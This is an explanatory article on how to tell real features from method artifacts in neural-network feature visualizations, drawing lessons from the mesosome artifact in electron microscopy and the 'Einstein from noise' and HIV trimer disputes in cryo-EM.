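# Telling real structure from method artifacts in neural network feature visualization

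## What a feature visualization is and what counts as an artifact

Feature visualization is a way of studying artificial neural networks, mostly those that process images. A researcher picks one part of a network, and an optimization program builds a synthetic picture that makes this part respond strongly. The picture should show, at least roughly, what the part detects. The method is used mainly in interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside trained networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, also list debugging and neuroscience among its uses. But the picture also depends on the program, and a viewer often cannot tell by looking whether the program or the network produced a given detail.

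*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives an example of a misleading first picture. The researchers visualized unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The first picture had two eyes and edges that all curved downward, so someone who saw only that picture might infer that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimized several pictures together, adding a term to the objective that increases the more the pictures differ. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture seemed a better interpretation. Photographs from the dataset that activate the unit were broadly consistent with it. One showed a spoon close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate the unit, which is hard to explain if the unit detects dog heads.

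### Units, activations and gradients

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's outputs match the labels well enough.

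An activation is the number that some part of a layer produces for a particular input. A single neuron produces one activation. In a convolutional network such as GoogLeNet, the same small filter runs over every position in the image and produces a grid of activations called a channel, which can be averaged to give one number. A unit is any part of the network whose response to an input is a single number. It may be a neuron, a channel or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mix of many neurons. The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" as synonyms.

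The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the image lists, for each pixel and colour, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter in that colour. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradient used to update the weights during training.

### Activation maximization

Most feature visualizations come from activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The program starts from random noise, runs it through the network, computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation and shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. Then it does the same with the altered image. Nguyen and colleagues write the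 step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x_t)$ is the unit's activation on it, and $\epsilon$ is a step size that the researcher picks by trial. The run ends after a set number of steps, or once the activation reaches some threshold.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the unit computes three times the first minus the second. The gradient is then (3, −1) everywhere. If the starting image is (0.2, 0.5), the activation is 0.1. One step of size 0.1 changes the image to (0.5, 0.4) and raises the activation to 1.1, and the next gives (0.8, 0.3) and 2.1. Every step adds 1, without limit, and the pixels soon leave the range a screen can display. Erhan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the image after each step to the average norm, or overall magnitude, of the images in the dataset. Under such a limit, the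 best image for the toy unit is proportional to its weights, (3, −1), so the picture represents this simple unit exactly. Units in deeper layers are nonlinear. Their activation can have many separate peaks across the space of images, and the procedure climbs one of them, which may not be the highest.

Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting noise matters. They tried nine random starts on small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12. To their surprise, most starts gave roughly the same pattern. This is reassuring about the optimizer, but it is weak evidence that the pattern is complete. Nguyen and colleagues later reported the same convergence, although some units prefer several quite different kinds of input. For example, one unit in the classifier CaffeNet responded to both human faces and lion faces. Nine matching pictures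 may therefore all show just one of the kinds of input a unit prefers.

On larger networks the bare rule fails in a more obvious way. The image fills with fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly and looks like nothing. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, made for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, which the network does classify as a bell pepper. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a penalty, constraint or image encoding that steers the result away from noise. In its simplest form the program maximizes

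$$a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is large for images of an unwanted kind and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took $R$ to be the sum of the squared pixel values. Any regularizer expresses a prior, an assumption about what images look like, and so contributes something to the picture.

Researchers also choose which number to maximize. To picture whole classes, Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score instead of the probability the network computes from all the scores. A program can raise that probability just by making the other classes less likely, and maximizing it gave them poor pictures.

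A working recipe has many such settings. For most of their images, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. They represented the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and before each step they shifted, rescaled and rotated it by small random amounts. The core method has changed little since 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) starts from the same objective and update rule. Most of the changes have been to the regularizers. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) names MaCo as probably the latest of these. MaCo fixes the strength of each spatial frequency to the dataset's average and lets the optimizer change only the phase, which determines where the light and dark bands fall.

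### Saliency maps, dataset examples and SAE features

Feature visualizations are easy to confuse with saliency maps, and some authors have called both "feature visualization". A saliency map marks which parts of one input mattered to the network's output. Simonyan and colleagues introduced theirs in the same paper as their class pictures, and both use the same gradient. For a saliency map, the program computes the gradient once, at a real photograph, and displays its size at each pixel. (In the toy case the map would be (3, 1), so the first pixel matters three times as much as the second.) For a feature visualization, it adds the gradient to the image and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A saliency map that is right about one photograph may not apply to the next, whereas a feature visualization is meant to explain a unit's "general sensitivity", as Geirhos and colleagues put it,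 so a single picture is used to make a claim about every input.

Top-activating dataset examples are the real images, from a large collection run through the network, to which a unit responds most. Because they are real, nothing in them was produced by an optimizer. The collection also contains images that activate the unit only moderately, which activation maximization seldom shows. However, dataset examples can be ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and that the customary top nine images may show only one of the things the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization does better here because it separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies it. Their argument is fair in principle, but with unit 143 they needed varied optimized images to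 suggest fur and the photographs to check it.

A feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a unit, so researchers can visualize it. An SAE is a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons and channels often respond to unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues found that unit 55 of layer mixed4e in GoogLeNet responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A researcher can run activation maximization on an SAE feature or collect dataset examples for it. Either way, the pictures depend on both the SAE and the original model.

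### When a pattern is an artifact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimenters sometimes use "artifact" for results that are not manifestations of the natural phenomena. This everyday definition gives no way to identify such results. The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, both at Washington University in St. Louis, found no standard definition in the philosophy of science and developed their own, which the university describes in *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*. The causal part of their definition is that something intrudes on the chain of causes that should link the object under study to the data. The pragmatic part is that what the researcher wants to learn determines which chain is the right one. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. To an anatomist these are artifacts, since no kidney contains sparkles,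 but to a doctor they are a sign that something in the kidney is scattering sound in a distinctive way.

In feature visualization, an artifact is a pattern that the method produced but that someone takes to show something about the unit. Whether a pattern counts as an artifact therefore depends on what the image is used for. The noisy image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper is an artifact if it is used to show what the unit responds to in photographs. A security researcher who wants to know which strange inputs can fool the classifier would correctly call the same image a finding.

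Getting the same pattern from repeated runs does not rule out an artifact either. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, describes artifacts as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument and the world interact. In one of his examples, from signal processing, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents the height of the signal there. An artifact can therefore appear in every rerun and still carry information for a reader who knows where it came from.

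### Four claims a picture can support

Since the verdict depends on the claim, it helps to separate the claims that people make from these pictures. There are four, each going further than the one before. For unit 143 they might run:

1. This input excites the unit. The picture with two eyes and downward curves strongly activates unit 143.
2. This is what the unit responds to in natural images. In photographs, unit 143 responds to the tops of dogs' heads (or to fur).
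3. The network uses it. GoogLeNet relies on unit 143 when it classifies photographs of dogs.
4. The network will behave in a certain way. GoogLeNet will label a fur-coloured spoon as a dog.

Checking whether an input excites a unit only requires running it through the network and reading the unit's activation. But the input may excite other units just as much. For example, Nguyen and colleagues say an image optimized for CaffeNet's hartebeest output is likely to also activate its output for the impala, a similar-looking antelope.

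The eyes in the first picture of unit 143 are part of an input that excites the unit, and they are misleading only as a guide to what it responds to in photographs. It is unclear where they came from. Olah and colleagues warn that the term that makes pictures differ from one another can make stray eyes appear, but this picture was made without that term. The unit may respond a little to eyes, since eyes in photographs of dogs usually have fur around them.

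Even good evidence about what the unit responds to doesn't show whether the network uses those responses. Later layers may give the unit's output very little weight, and to find out, a researcher would have to switch the unit off and see what changes. Predicting the network's behaviour is even harder. The spoon activated unit 143, but GoogLeNet's label for the spoon also depended on hundreds of other units.

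In a 2020 critique that Geirhos and colleagues quote, Leavitt and Morcos warn that such pictures encourage three assumptions: that the visualization is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. These assumptions lead a reader from one item on the list to the next, and people tend to make all three at once when they see a dog in the picture.

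### Where false patterns come from

A pattern that misleads about the unit can enter at several points.

- **Optimizer:** gradient steps climb whichever peak the starting image and the step settings lead to, so the picture may show a minor or untypical one.
- **Regularizer:** a prior strong enough to make the image look natural can also supply content, and with a trained image generator, Olah and colleagues concede, it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the prior.
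- **Architecture:** pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions put checkerboard patterns into the gradient, which is one reason to run a randomization test, a comparison with the same network after someone has scrambled its weights or training labels.
- **Selection of examples:** the researchers behind *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) searched at random for settings that gave interpretable images, so their method favoured pictures that people can read.
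- **Viewer:** people readily see eyes and faces in ambiguous shapes, and a picture that they recognize easily need not be one that excites the unit more, since the same 2016 paper found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its picture was.

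## Lessons from the microscope: the mesosome and the Golgi apparatus

Biologists had to tell real structure from artifacts in microscope images long before anyone visualized a neural network. An electron microscope works in a vacuum, and its beam can only pass through very thin material, so it cannot be used on a living cell. In the 1950s biologists killed cells with chemicals, dried them, embedded them in resin and cut them into thin slices. Any of these steps could change what they later saw.

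Mesosomes, which microscopists saw inside bacteria from 1953 on, turned out to be artifacts of sample preparation. Many biologists suspected the same of the Golgi apparatus, but it turned out to be real. The chemical osmium tetroxide played a part in both disputes.

### How bacteria came to have mesosomes

Osmium tetroxide is a fixative, a chemical that stops a cell's processes and holds its parts in place. It also contains a heavy metal, which electron microscopes of the time needed to form an image. In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw dense bodies at the edge of sectioned *Bacillus cereus* cells. The bodies lay close to the growing wall that divides one cell into two, so Chapman and Hillier speculated that they helped build the wall. Later pictures showed a bag of membranes attached to the cell membrane, and in 1960 Philip Fitz-James named it the mesosome.

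Proposals about its function followed quickly. *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (Higgins and Daneo-Moore, 1974) lists energy production, DNA replication, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation among the proposed functions. Most of these proposals were based on where mesosomes were in the cell and how many there were. There was little biochemical evidence, since nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical marker that clearly occurred only in mesosomes.

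The pictures also fit a popular theory. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues proposed that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane, which pulls the two copies apart as it grows. In sections of *Bacillus subtilis*, mesosomes seemed to touch the nucleoid, the region that holds the DNA. Antoinette Ryter's serial sections led to a model in which the mesosome anchors the DNA and then splits in two. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir from the University of Amsterdam's electron microscopy laboratory, describes how Woutera van Iterson, the laboratory's director, saw DNA threads running towards the membrane in *Escherichia coli* and took them as confirmation of Jacob's model.

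### Leaving out the fixative

Freeze-fracturing let microscopists view cells without chemical fixation. They freeze living cells, break them open in a vacuum, coat the broken surface with metal and view the replica. Frozen yeast cells could keep growing after thawing, which was a good sign that freezing did them little harm.

Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began to use the technique on *B. subtilis* around 1967. At first it seemed to confirm that mesosomes were real. *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (Nanninga, 1968) describes blunt protrusions on their outer surface and a smooth inner surface. He later compared cells fixed with osmium before freezing with cells that were only frozen. The fixed cells had many mesosomes, and the unfixed cells had few or none. Both groups went through the same freezing, fracturing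 and coating, so the difference had to come from the fixation.

Nanninga suggested in his 1971 paper that either mesosomes exist in living cells but need a fixative to stabilize them, or the fixative causes them to form by disturbing the cell's membrane metabolism. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that his results met with disbelief at conferences and sometimes with open hostility. He had softened his real opinion in the last sentence of the 1971 paper, where he wrote only that "some care is needed".

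Higgins and Daneo-Moore repeated the comparison on another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*, and counted. They examined at least 50 cells for most treatments.

| Treatment before viewing | How viewed | Cells with mesosomes |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde, then osmium | Thin section | 78% |
| Osmium | Thin section | 66–68% |
| Glutaraldehyde | Freeze-fracture | 72% |
| Osmium | Freeze-fracture | 65% |
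| None, frozen directly | Freeze-fracture | 2% |
| None, chilled over ice | Freeze-fracture | 6% |
| Glycerol at 37 °C | Freeze-fracture | 27% |
| Glycerol after chilling | Freeze-fracture | 50% |

On average, about 5% of the unfixed cells without glycerol showed mesosomes, roughly 92% fewer than among fixed cells. The table's 65% figure for osmium-fixed cells is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from the best fractures. These cells seldom broke cleanly, and in most experiments only 8 to 14% of them showed mesosomes. The researchers left out smeared fractures because mesosomes rarely appeared in them, which comes close to choosing the data by the result.

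They then tested whether fixation makes mesosomes grow. In earlier work they had enlarged mesosomes by blocking protein synthesis while DNA synthesis continued, and a fixative that stopped some processes sooner than others might have the same effect. So they grew cells on radioactive building blocks, added fixative and, 30 minutes later, measured how much the cells had taken up. With 2.5% glutaraldehyde, the amount was 1.00 times the starting value for DNA, 0.98 for RNA and 1.00 for protein. Synthesis had stopped, so growth during fixation could not explain the mesosomes. However, a fixative could also produce them without synthesis, by rearranging existing membrane.

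Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that mesosomes are real. They suggested that a fracture usually cuts across an unfixed mesosome, which then looks no different from the material around it. Fixatives and glycerol would make the fracture follow the mesosome's surface instead, making it visible. Their own check on the cell membrane did not support this, since neither glycerol nor glutaraldehyde changed how often that membrane broke along its surface rather than across. They answered that the two kinds of membrane may behave differently, but they had no direct evidence for this.

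They also argued that mesosomes must be real because their size depends on DNA and protein synthesis. This argument is weak, because the damage a fixative does can depend on the state of the cell. For example, *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports many mesosome-like structures in *B. subtilis* grown with diaphorin, a compound that inhibits its growth, and no conspicuous ones in untreated cells. The paper treats mesosomes as fixation artifacts and interprets the excess as a sign that diaphorin had altered the membrane. Similarly, feature visualizations that differ from unit to unit show that the units influenced the pictures, but this doesn't establish that the pictures show what the units detect.

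### What settled the matter

Answering Higgins and Daneo-Moore required a way to view unfixed cells that did not depend on the path of a fracture. Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues used one in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983). They froze bacteria, using glucose to prevent freezing damage, cut the frozen cells into sections and viewed them without fixation, staining or drying. The sections showed detail down to about 3 nanometres and resolved the 5.5-nanometre membrane of *Staphylococcus aureus*, so a bag of membranes inside a cell should have been visible too. The researchers confirmed that mesosomes are artifacts, which "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation". Cutting did severe damage, but it always followed the direction of the cut, so they could recognize it and allow for it.

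By then many microbiologists already doubted mesosomes, and by the mid-1980s the field had largely given them up. Other experiments had shown that the fixatives directly damage membranes. In outline, mesosomes form when the damaged cell membrane folds inward into tubes and small sacs. Higgins and Daneo-Moore had also found a relevant effect of fixation, the loss of radioactive glycerol, which cells build mainly into lipids and other parts of the membrane.

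*Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, a study of stacked internal membranes in more complex cells, suggests how such folds can arise. If fixation draws water out of a compartment but leaves its membrane the same length, the membrane has to buckle. The researchers repeatedly found convoluted membranes after chemical fixation and never after high-pressure freezing. They propose buckling as an explanation for their own material, and the process in bacteria may differ.

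Fixation misled cell biologists in other cases too. In the 1970s Keith Porter used a high-voltage electron microscope on whole cells and saw a fine lattice of short filaments running between the known structures. He proposed that these filaments, called microtrabeculae, were a fourth part of the cytoskeleton, the cell's internal scaffolding, alongside its three known kinds of filament. Nobody knew what molecules they were made of, and most biologists now regard them as an artifact of certain kinds of fixation.

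### The Golgi apparatus

In 1898 the physician Camillo Golgi stained brain tissue with silver nitrate and saw a network inside neurons called Purkinje cells. Other biologists found the same structure in many kinds of cell. But according to *Morphological determination of localization and function of Golgi proteins* (Xing, Jian and colleagues, 2024), its existence was intensely disputed for about half of the next 125 years.

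The doubt was reasonable because biologists could see the network only after treating the cell with silver or osmium. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* (Han, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues, 2013) describes both treatments as prone to artifacts. If the metal tended to settle in a network wherever it met a certain mixture of cell contents, a sceptic would have expected the same pictures in just as many cell types.

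In the 1950s electron microscopists found a stack of flattened membrane sacs with small vesicles around it, for example in sea urchin eggs and the mouse pancreas, which persuaded most biologists that the Golgi apparatus was real. But these microscopists had generally fixed their cells with osmium tetroxide, one of the substances under suspicion, so their method was not independent of the earlier ones. Han and colleagues note that even the present picture of the Golgi's architecture relies on metal staining. The new images did add detail, and a regular stack of separate sacs is harder to explain as a stray deposit of metal than a vague network is. That alone could hardly have settled the question, since mesosomes also had an intricate structure that recurred from cell to cell.

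Stronger evidence for the Golgi apparatus came after biologists had accepted it. From the 1960s they fixed cells with aldehydes, which do not contain heavy metals, and located particular enzymes within the stack. They found that the enzymes that modify sugar chains on proteins sit in different sacs, arranged from the side where proteins enter to the side where they leave. This arrangement matched a chemical process that biologists could study by other means. None of the many functions proposed for mesosomes received such support.

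Fast freezing later let researchers do without the fixative and the stain as well. Aldehydes take seconds to minutes to link a cell's molecules together, while freezing immobilizes them within 10 to 20 milliseconds. The green alga *Ostreococcus tauri* is so small that researchers could freeze it and image the whole cell without slicing or staining it. They found a single Golgi stack of five sacs. In frozen sections of mammalian cells, the Golgi had the same general form as in cells prepared by the better resin methods. Unlike mesosomes, the Golgi still appeared without fixative or stain, but this evidence came decades after most biologists had stopped doubting that it was real.

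Some details looked different in frozen cells. Han and colleagues describe protein complexes attached to the sacs that nobody had reported in resin-embedded cells, and they warn that poor fixation can create false connections between neighbouring sacs. But inward folds of the sacs, which people often attribute to fixation, looked much the same in frozen sections. So knowing that a structure is real does not settle whether each detail in its image is real.

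The bacterial nucleoid is a useful comparison for both cases. Nanninga (1969), in *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation*, reports that fixation created strong contrast between the nucleoid and the rest of the cell, and that the DNA fibres looked delicate or clumped depending on how well the fixation had gone. Without fixation the nucleoid was hard to make out, and in the frozen sections of Dubochet and colleagues it was an ill-defined central area in growing cells. Yet genetic experiments had shown, without any electron microscope, that bacteria certainly have DNA. Higgins and Daneo-Moore were wrong that mesosomes are present but invisible in unfixed cells, but the nucleoid is present in those cells and hard to see.

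### Whether agreement between methods is a good test

Philosophers of science have used mesosomes to argue about robustness, the general rule that a result deserves more trust if independent methods agree on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains that independent methods use different physical processes and rely on different theoretical assumptions. The standard example is Avogadro's number, which links the weight of a substance to the number of its molecules. The physicist Jean Perrin counted thirteen independent ways of measuring it, and their agreement helped establish that atoms exist.

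Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the rule fails for mesosomes. *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) summarizes his case that microscopists spent 15 years reading pictures from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes, then concluded that the preparations had produced the mesosomes. Rasmussen also thought the microscopists were caught in what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress, in which scientists trust a result because the technique is good but judge the technique by whether it gives the right result.

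The 1974 counts support part of this. Mesosomes appeared in 78% of thin sections and 72% of freeze-fractures of glutaraldehyde-fixed cells. This close agreement was poor evidence about living cells, because both sets of cells had gone through the fixative. Robustness requires independent methods, so the case doesn't refute it, but it does show how easily a shared step goes unnoticed when the rest of the procedure differs. Rasmussen's claim about what scientists actually did is better supported, at least in this instance, because Higgins and Daneo-Moore had conflicting results from fixed and unfixed cells and still accepted the mesosome.

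Culp replies that the more robust body of data eventually went against mesosomes, and that microscopists rightly used robustness as a criterion. The later evidence fits her account, since freeze-fracturing and frozen sections form images in different ways and both counted against mesosomes. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has a measure for comparing degrees of robustness. In 1974 a simple count of preparations would have favoured mesosomes, which appeared after glutaraldehyde, osmium or glycerol, in sections and in fractures, and were scarce only in cells that had received none of these chemicals. Culp's defence works if preparations without the suspect chemicals get far more weight than the others, but assigning that weight already requires some idea of what the chemicals do.

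In *Mesosomes*, Hudson (1999) rejects robustness and says that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they trusted images to the extent that they had reason to think the process behind them was faithful. They first believed that fixation was faithful, and changed their minds when experiments showed that fixatives damage membranes. This describes the work of Dubochet and colleagues well, because they gave specific reasons to trust frozen sections and explained how to recognize the damage from cutting. But a process can be reliable for one structure and unreliable for another. Freezing left yeast cells alive, but freeze-fracturing still barely showed the nucleoid. Higgins and Daneo-Moore claimed this kind of local failure, so general confidence in freezing was not enough to refute them.

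Marcel Weber, whose view the same encyclopedia entry describes, thinks no special rule is necessary. On his account, microbiologists ran an ordinary causal experiment in which they changed the fixation and checked whether mesosomes appeared or disappeared. This account fits Nanninga's comparison best, and it also explains why the comparison left room for doubt. The comparison showed that fixation causes mesosomes to appear in pictures, but fixation could do so either by creating them or by making existing ones visible. The frozen sections and the evidence of membrane damage made it much more plausible that fixation created them.

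Rasmussen replied in 2001, and Hudson answered in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003). Nanninga, who had done the original experiments, remarks that "epistemologists disagree about thinking about science". Still, someone judging a picture can combine the accounts more easily than the dispute suggests. Agreement between methods is good evidence when they differ in the step that might have produced the pattern, and finding that step requires knowing what causes what in the process.

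### Criteria for judging a picture

The mesosome case supports varying the preparation, especially the part that might have produced the structure. Microscopists had looked at fixed sections for more than a decade, and a thousand more prepared the same way would not have shown whether mesosomes were real. In feature visualization, the preparation includes the starting noise, the regularizer, the image encoding and the random shifts between steps. If nine runs start from different noise but use the same regularizer, and all nine images contain eyes, the regularizer may still be responsible, just as osmium could produce the same artifact in nine different bacteria.

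Evidence from a method that avoids the suspect step should therefore count for more than evidence from another method that includes it. For feature visualization, such evidence can come from photographs that activate the unit, and researchers sometimes have independent evidence about what a unit does. Before treating agreement between two methods as support, it helps to list the steps they share. Two feature visualization programs may look quite different and still follow gradients through the same pooling layers. Computation also introduces its own artifacts, which can arise even when the input is pure noise.

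A pattern that disappears under another method may still be real, because the other method may be unable to show it. Dismissing the pattern as an artifact therefore requires an explanation of how it arose. Membrane damage explained mesosomes, and the network's architecture explains the checkerboards in some feature visualizations. We have no comparable explanation for the eyes in the first picture of unit 143, so their absence from some of the later pictures does not show that the method created them.

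A result from an unreliable method can still be true. The sceptics were right that silver and osmium stains could mislead, but anyone who concluded that cells have no Golgi apparatus was wrong. If a feature visualization comes from a method with known faults, it no longer supports the claim based on it, and that claim becomes an open question again. The claim that the unit does not respond to what the picture shows needs its own evidence.

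## Lessons from computed images: Einstein from noise and the dead salmon

Osmium tetroxide made mesosomes out of membrane that was already in the cell, but a computer program can produce a convincing structure from data that contain no object, if it searches the data for a match. The best-known example in microscopy is a portrait of Albert Einstein that emerges from random noise. In brain imaging, it is a dead salmon whose brain seems to respond to photographs of people.

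### How noise turns into Einstein

Researchers use cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) to find the shapes of proteins. They freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice and image them with an electron beam. The beam damages the protein, so they keep the dose low, and each image contains much more noise than signal. Averaging thousands of images cancels the noise and preserves the protein's signal. But the copies lie in the ice at different positions and angles, so a program first has to align the images, often by comparing each one with a template, a picture of roughly what the researchers expect to see.

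Now suppose that the images contain only white noise, an independent random value in every pixel, and that the template is a photograph of Einstein. The program does the following:

1. It slides one noise image across the photograph and computes at each position how well the two match.
2. It shifts the noise image to the position with the best match.
3. It repeats this for every other noise image.
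4. It averages the shifted images.

The average would fade to a uniform grey without the shifts, but with them it shows Einstein's face. Any noise image has some position at which it happens to be slightly brighter where the photograph is bright. The program shifts each image to that position, so the chance resemblances add up while the rest of the noise cancels. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reprints a 2009 example in which 1,000 images of white noise produced the face.

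In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) explained why the average looks so much like the template. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, and the phases largely determine edges and outlines. For normally distributed white noise, they proved that the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error inversely proportional to the number of images. The strengths need not converge, so the average can have the template's outlines but different contrast. With some other kinds of noise, the phases don't converge either, but the average still correlates positively with the template.

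### A version small enough to work through

The effect is easier to follow if the program can't slide the images. Instead, it flips an image's sign, swapping light and dark, whenever the image correlates negatively with the template. The template $t$ has unit length (its squared pixel values add up to 1). The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each pixel.

Every noise image has a component along the template, $z$, and a remainder at right angles to it. The component $z$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its standard deviation is also $\sigma$. Flipping replaces $z$ with its absolute value, which has the mean

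$$E|z| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

The remainder is just as random after the flip as before, so it averages to zero. The average of the flipped images tends to $0.80\,\sigma\,t$, a faint copy of the template. Without the flips, the average would tend to zero.

With few images, leftover noise hides the copy. For $M$ images of $d$ pixels, the leftover noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/M}$, so the correlation between the average and the template is about

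$$r = \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{0.64 + d/M}}$$

With 10,000 pixels, this gives:

| Noise images in the average | Correlation with the template | Correlation between two independent averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that if a researcher splits 200,000 images of pure noise into two halves and processes them separately, the results correlate at 0.86. Even a careful researcher could mistake this for strong confirmation. Agreement between halves proves nothing if both go through the same template, just as agreement between thin sections and freeze-fractures proved little when both sets of cells had gone through the fixative. Cryo-EM researchers compare independently processed halves, a check they call the gold standard. The check is more useful if they start from a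 blurred template, because any fine detail the halves share can't then have come from the template.

Einstein appeared after only 1,000 images, when the table gives a correlation of just 0.24. The difference is that a program that slides images has many more chances to find a match. The best of 10,000 independent tries lies almost four noise levels above zero, compared with an average of 0.80 for a sign flip, and 1,000 images would then correlate with the template at nearly 0.8. (Neighbouring positions of a real photograph look alike, so they don't count as fully independent tries.)

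Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, proved that in a model closer to cryo-EM, the bias also persists however many observations are averaged. Their program aligns clouds of points by rotating or reflecting them, and its input may be only a flattened view of each cloud. When the data are pure noise, the expected result is the template, stretched or squeezed along its own main directions. More observations reduce the random scatter around this result, which makes the false structure more stable.

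An average made mostly by the template looks much the same whether or not the images contain a weak signal. Yin and Ling proved that, for templates with enough independent directions, the change in the average grows only with the square of the signal's strength. The sign-flip version behaves the same way. If every image contains the template's picture at a quarter of the noise level, with a random sign, the average rises from 0.80 to 0.82 times the noise level. At half the noise level, it rises to 0.90. The model leaves out several parts of cryo-EM, including the microscope's optics and the sorting of images into classes. It shows that alignment can produce such an average, but judging any particular published structure requires other evidence.

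### The dispute over an HIV protein

In 2013 Youdong Mao and colleagues published a cryo-EM structure of the HIV trimer, a spike of three matching parts on the surface of the virus and a possible vaccine target. Their model had a cavity at the centre of the spike. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) contrasts it with a rival structure that had three helices there. The dispute continued in four follow-up articles in *PNAS*, which had published the model. According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the images contained any biological information or only noise.

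Other structures soon provided evidence against the cavity. The Scientist reported that three papers from late October 2013, by two separate groups, arrived at similar structures that contradicted Mao's. NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer*, a page from an electron microscopy centre, notes that researchers had solved the structure independently by cryo-EM and by X-ray crystallography. Crystallography uses how a crystal scatters X-rays, so it avoids the suspect step of aligning noisy particle images.

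Vargas, Otón and colleagues (2016) later tested the original images in *Particle alignment reliability in single particle electron cryomicroscopy*. They reasoned that an image of a real particle should match the finished structure best from one direction, or from a few directions close together, while an image of noise should match about equally well from widely scattered directions. They turned this into a score between 0 and 1 and applied it to about 1,000 images from each side of the dispute. A rival structure by Bartesaghi and colleagues scored 0.98 with its own images, far higher than with patches of pure noise from the same micrographs (the large microscope images from which researchers cut out the particles). Mao's structure scored 0.23 with its own images. *Quantitative analysis of 3D alignment quality* applied a related test to all the available particles, 124,478 for Mao's structure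 and 88,125 for its rival, and reached the same conclusion.

These scores are less decisive than the gap between 0.98 and 0.23 suggests. Vargas and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient, because images can agree closely on a wrong direction. The gap between good and bad structures is also smaller in other cases. A clearly wrong structure of the bacterial protein GroEL scored 0.70, while a correct one scored 0.82. The researchers had also lowered the pass mark from 0.80 to 0.75 after finding correct structures that scored close to 0.75. Still, the low score and the independent structures together leave little reason to believe the cavity is real. It is harder to tell whether Mao's images contained only noise, because a structure can also be wrong when its images contain some real particles.

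### Choosing the noise that fits

The dispute also drew attention to an earlier step, finding the particles in the micrograph before aligning them. In template matching, a program scans the micrograph and keeps every patch whose correlation with a template exceeds some threshold. *Semi-automated selection of cryo-EM particles in RELION-1.3*, which describes such a method for the program RELION, warns that this is a "potentially dangerous pitfall" and cites the comments on the HIV structure.

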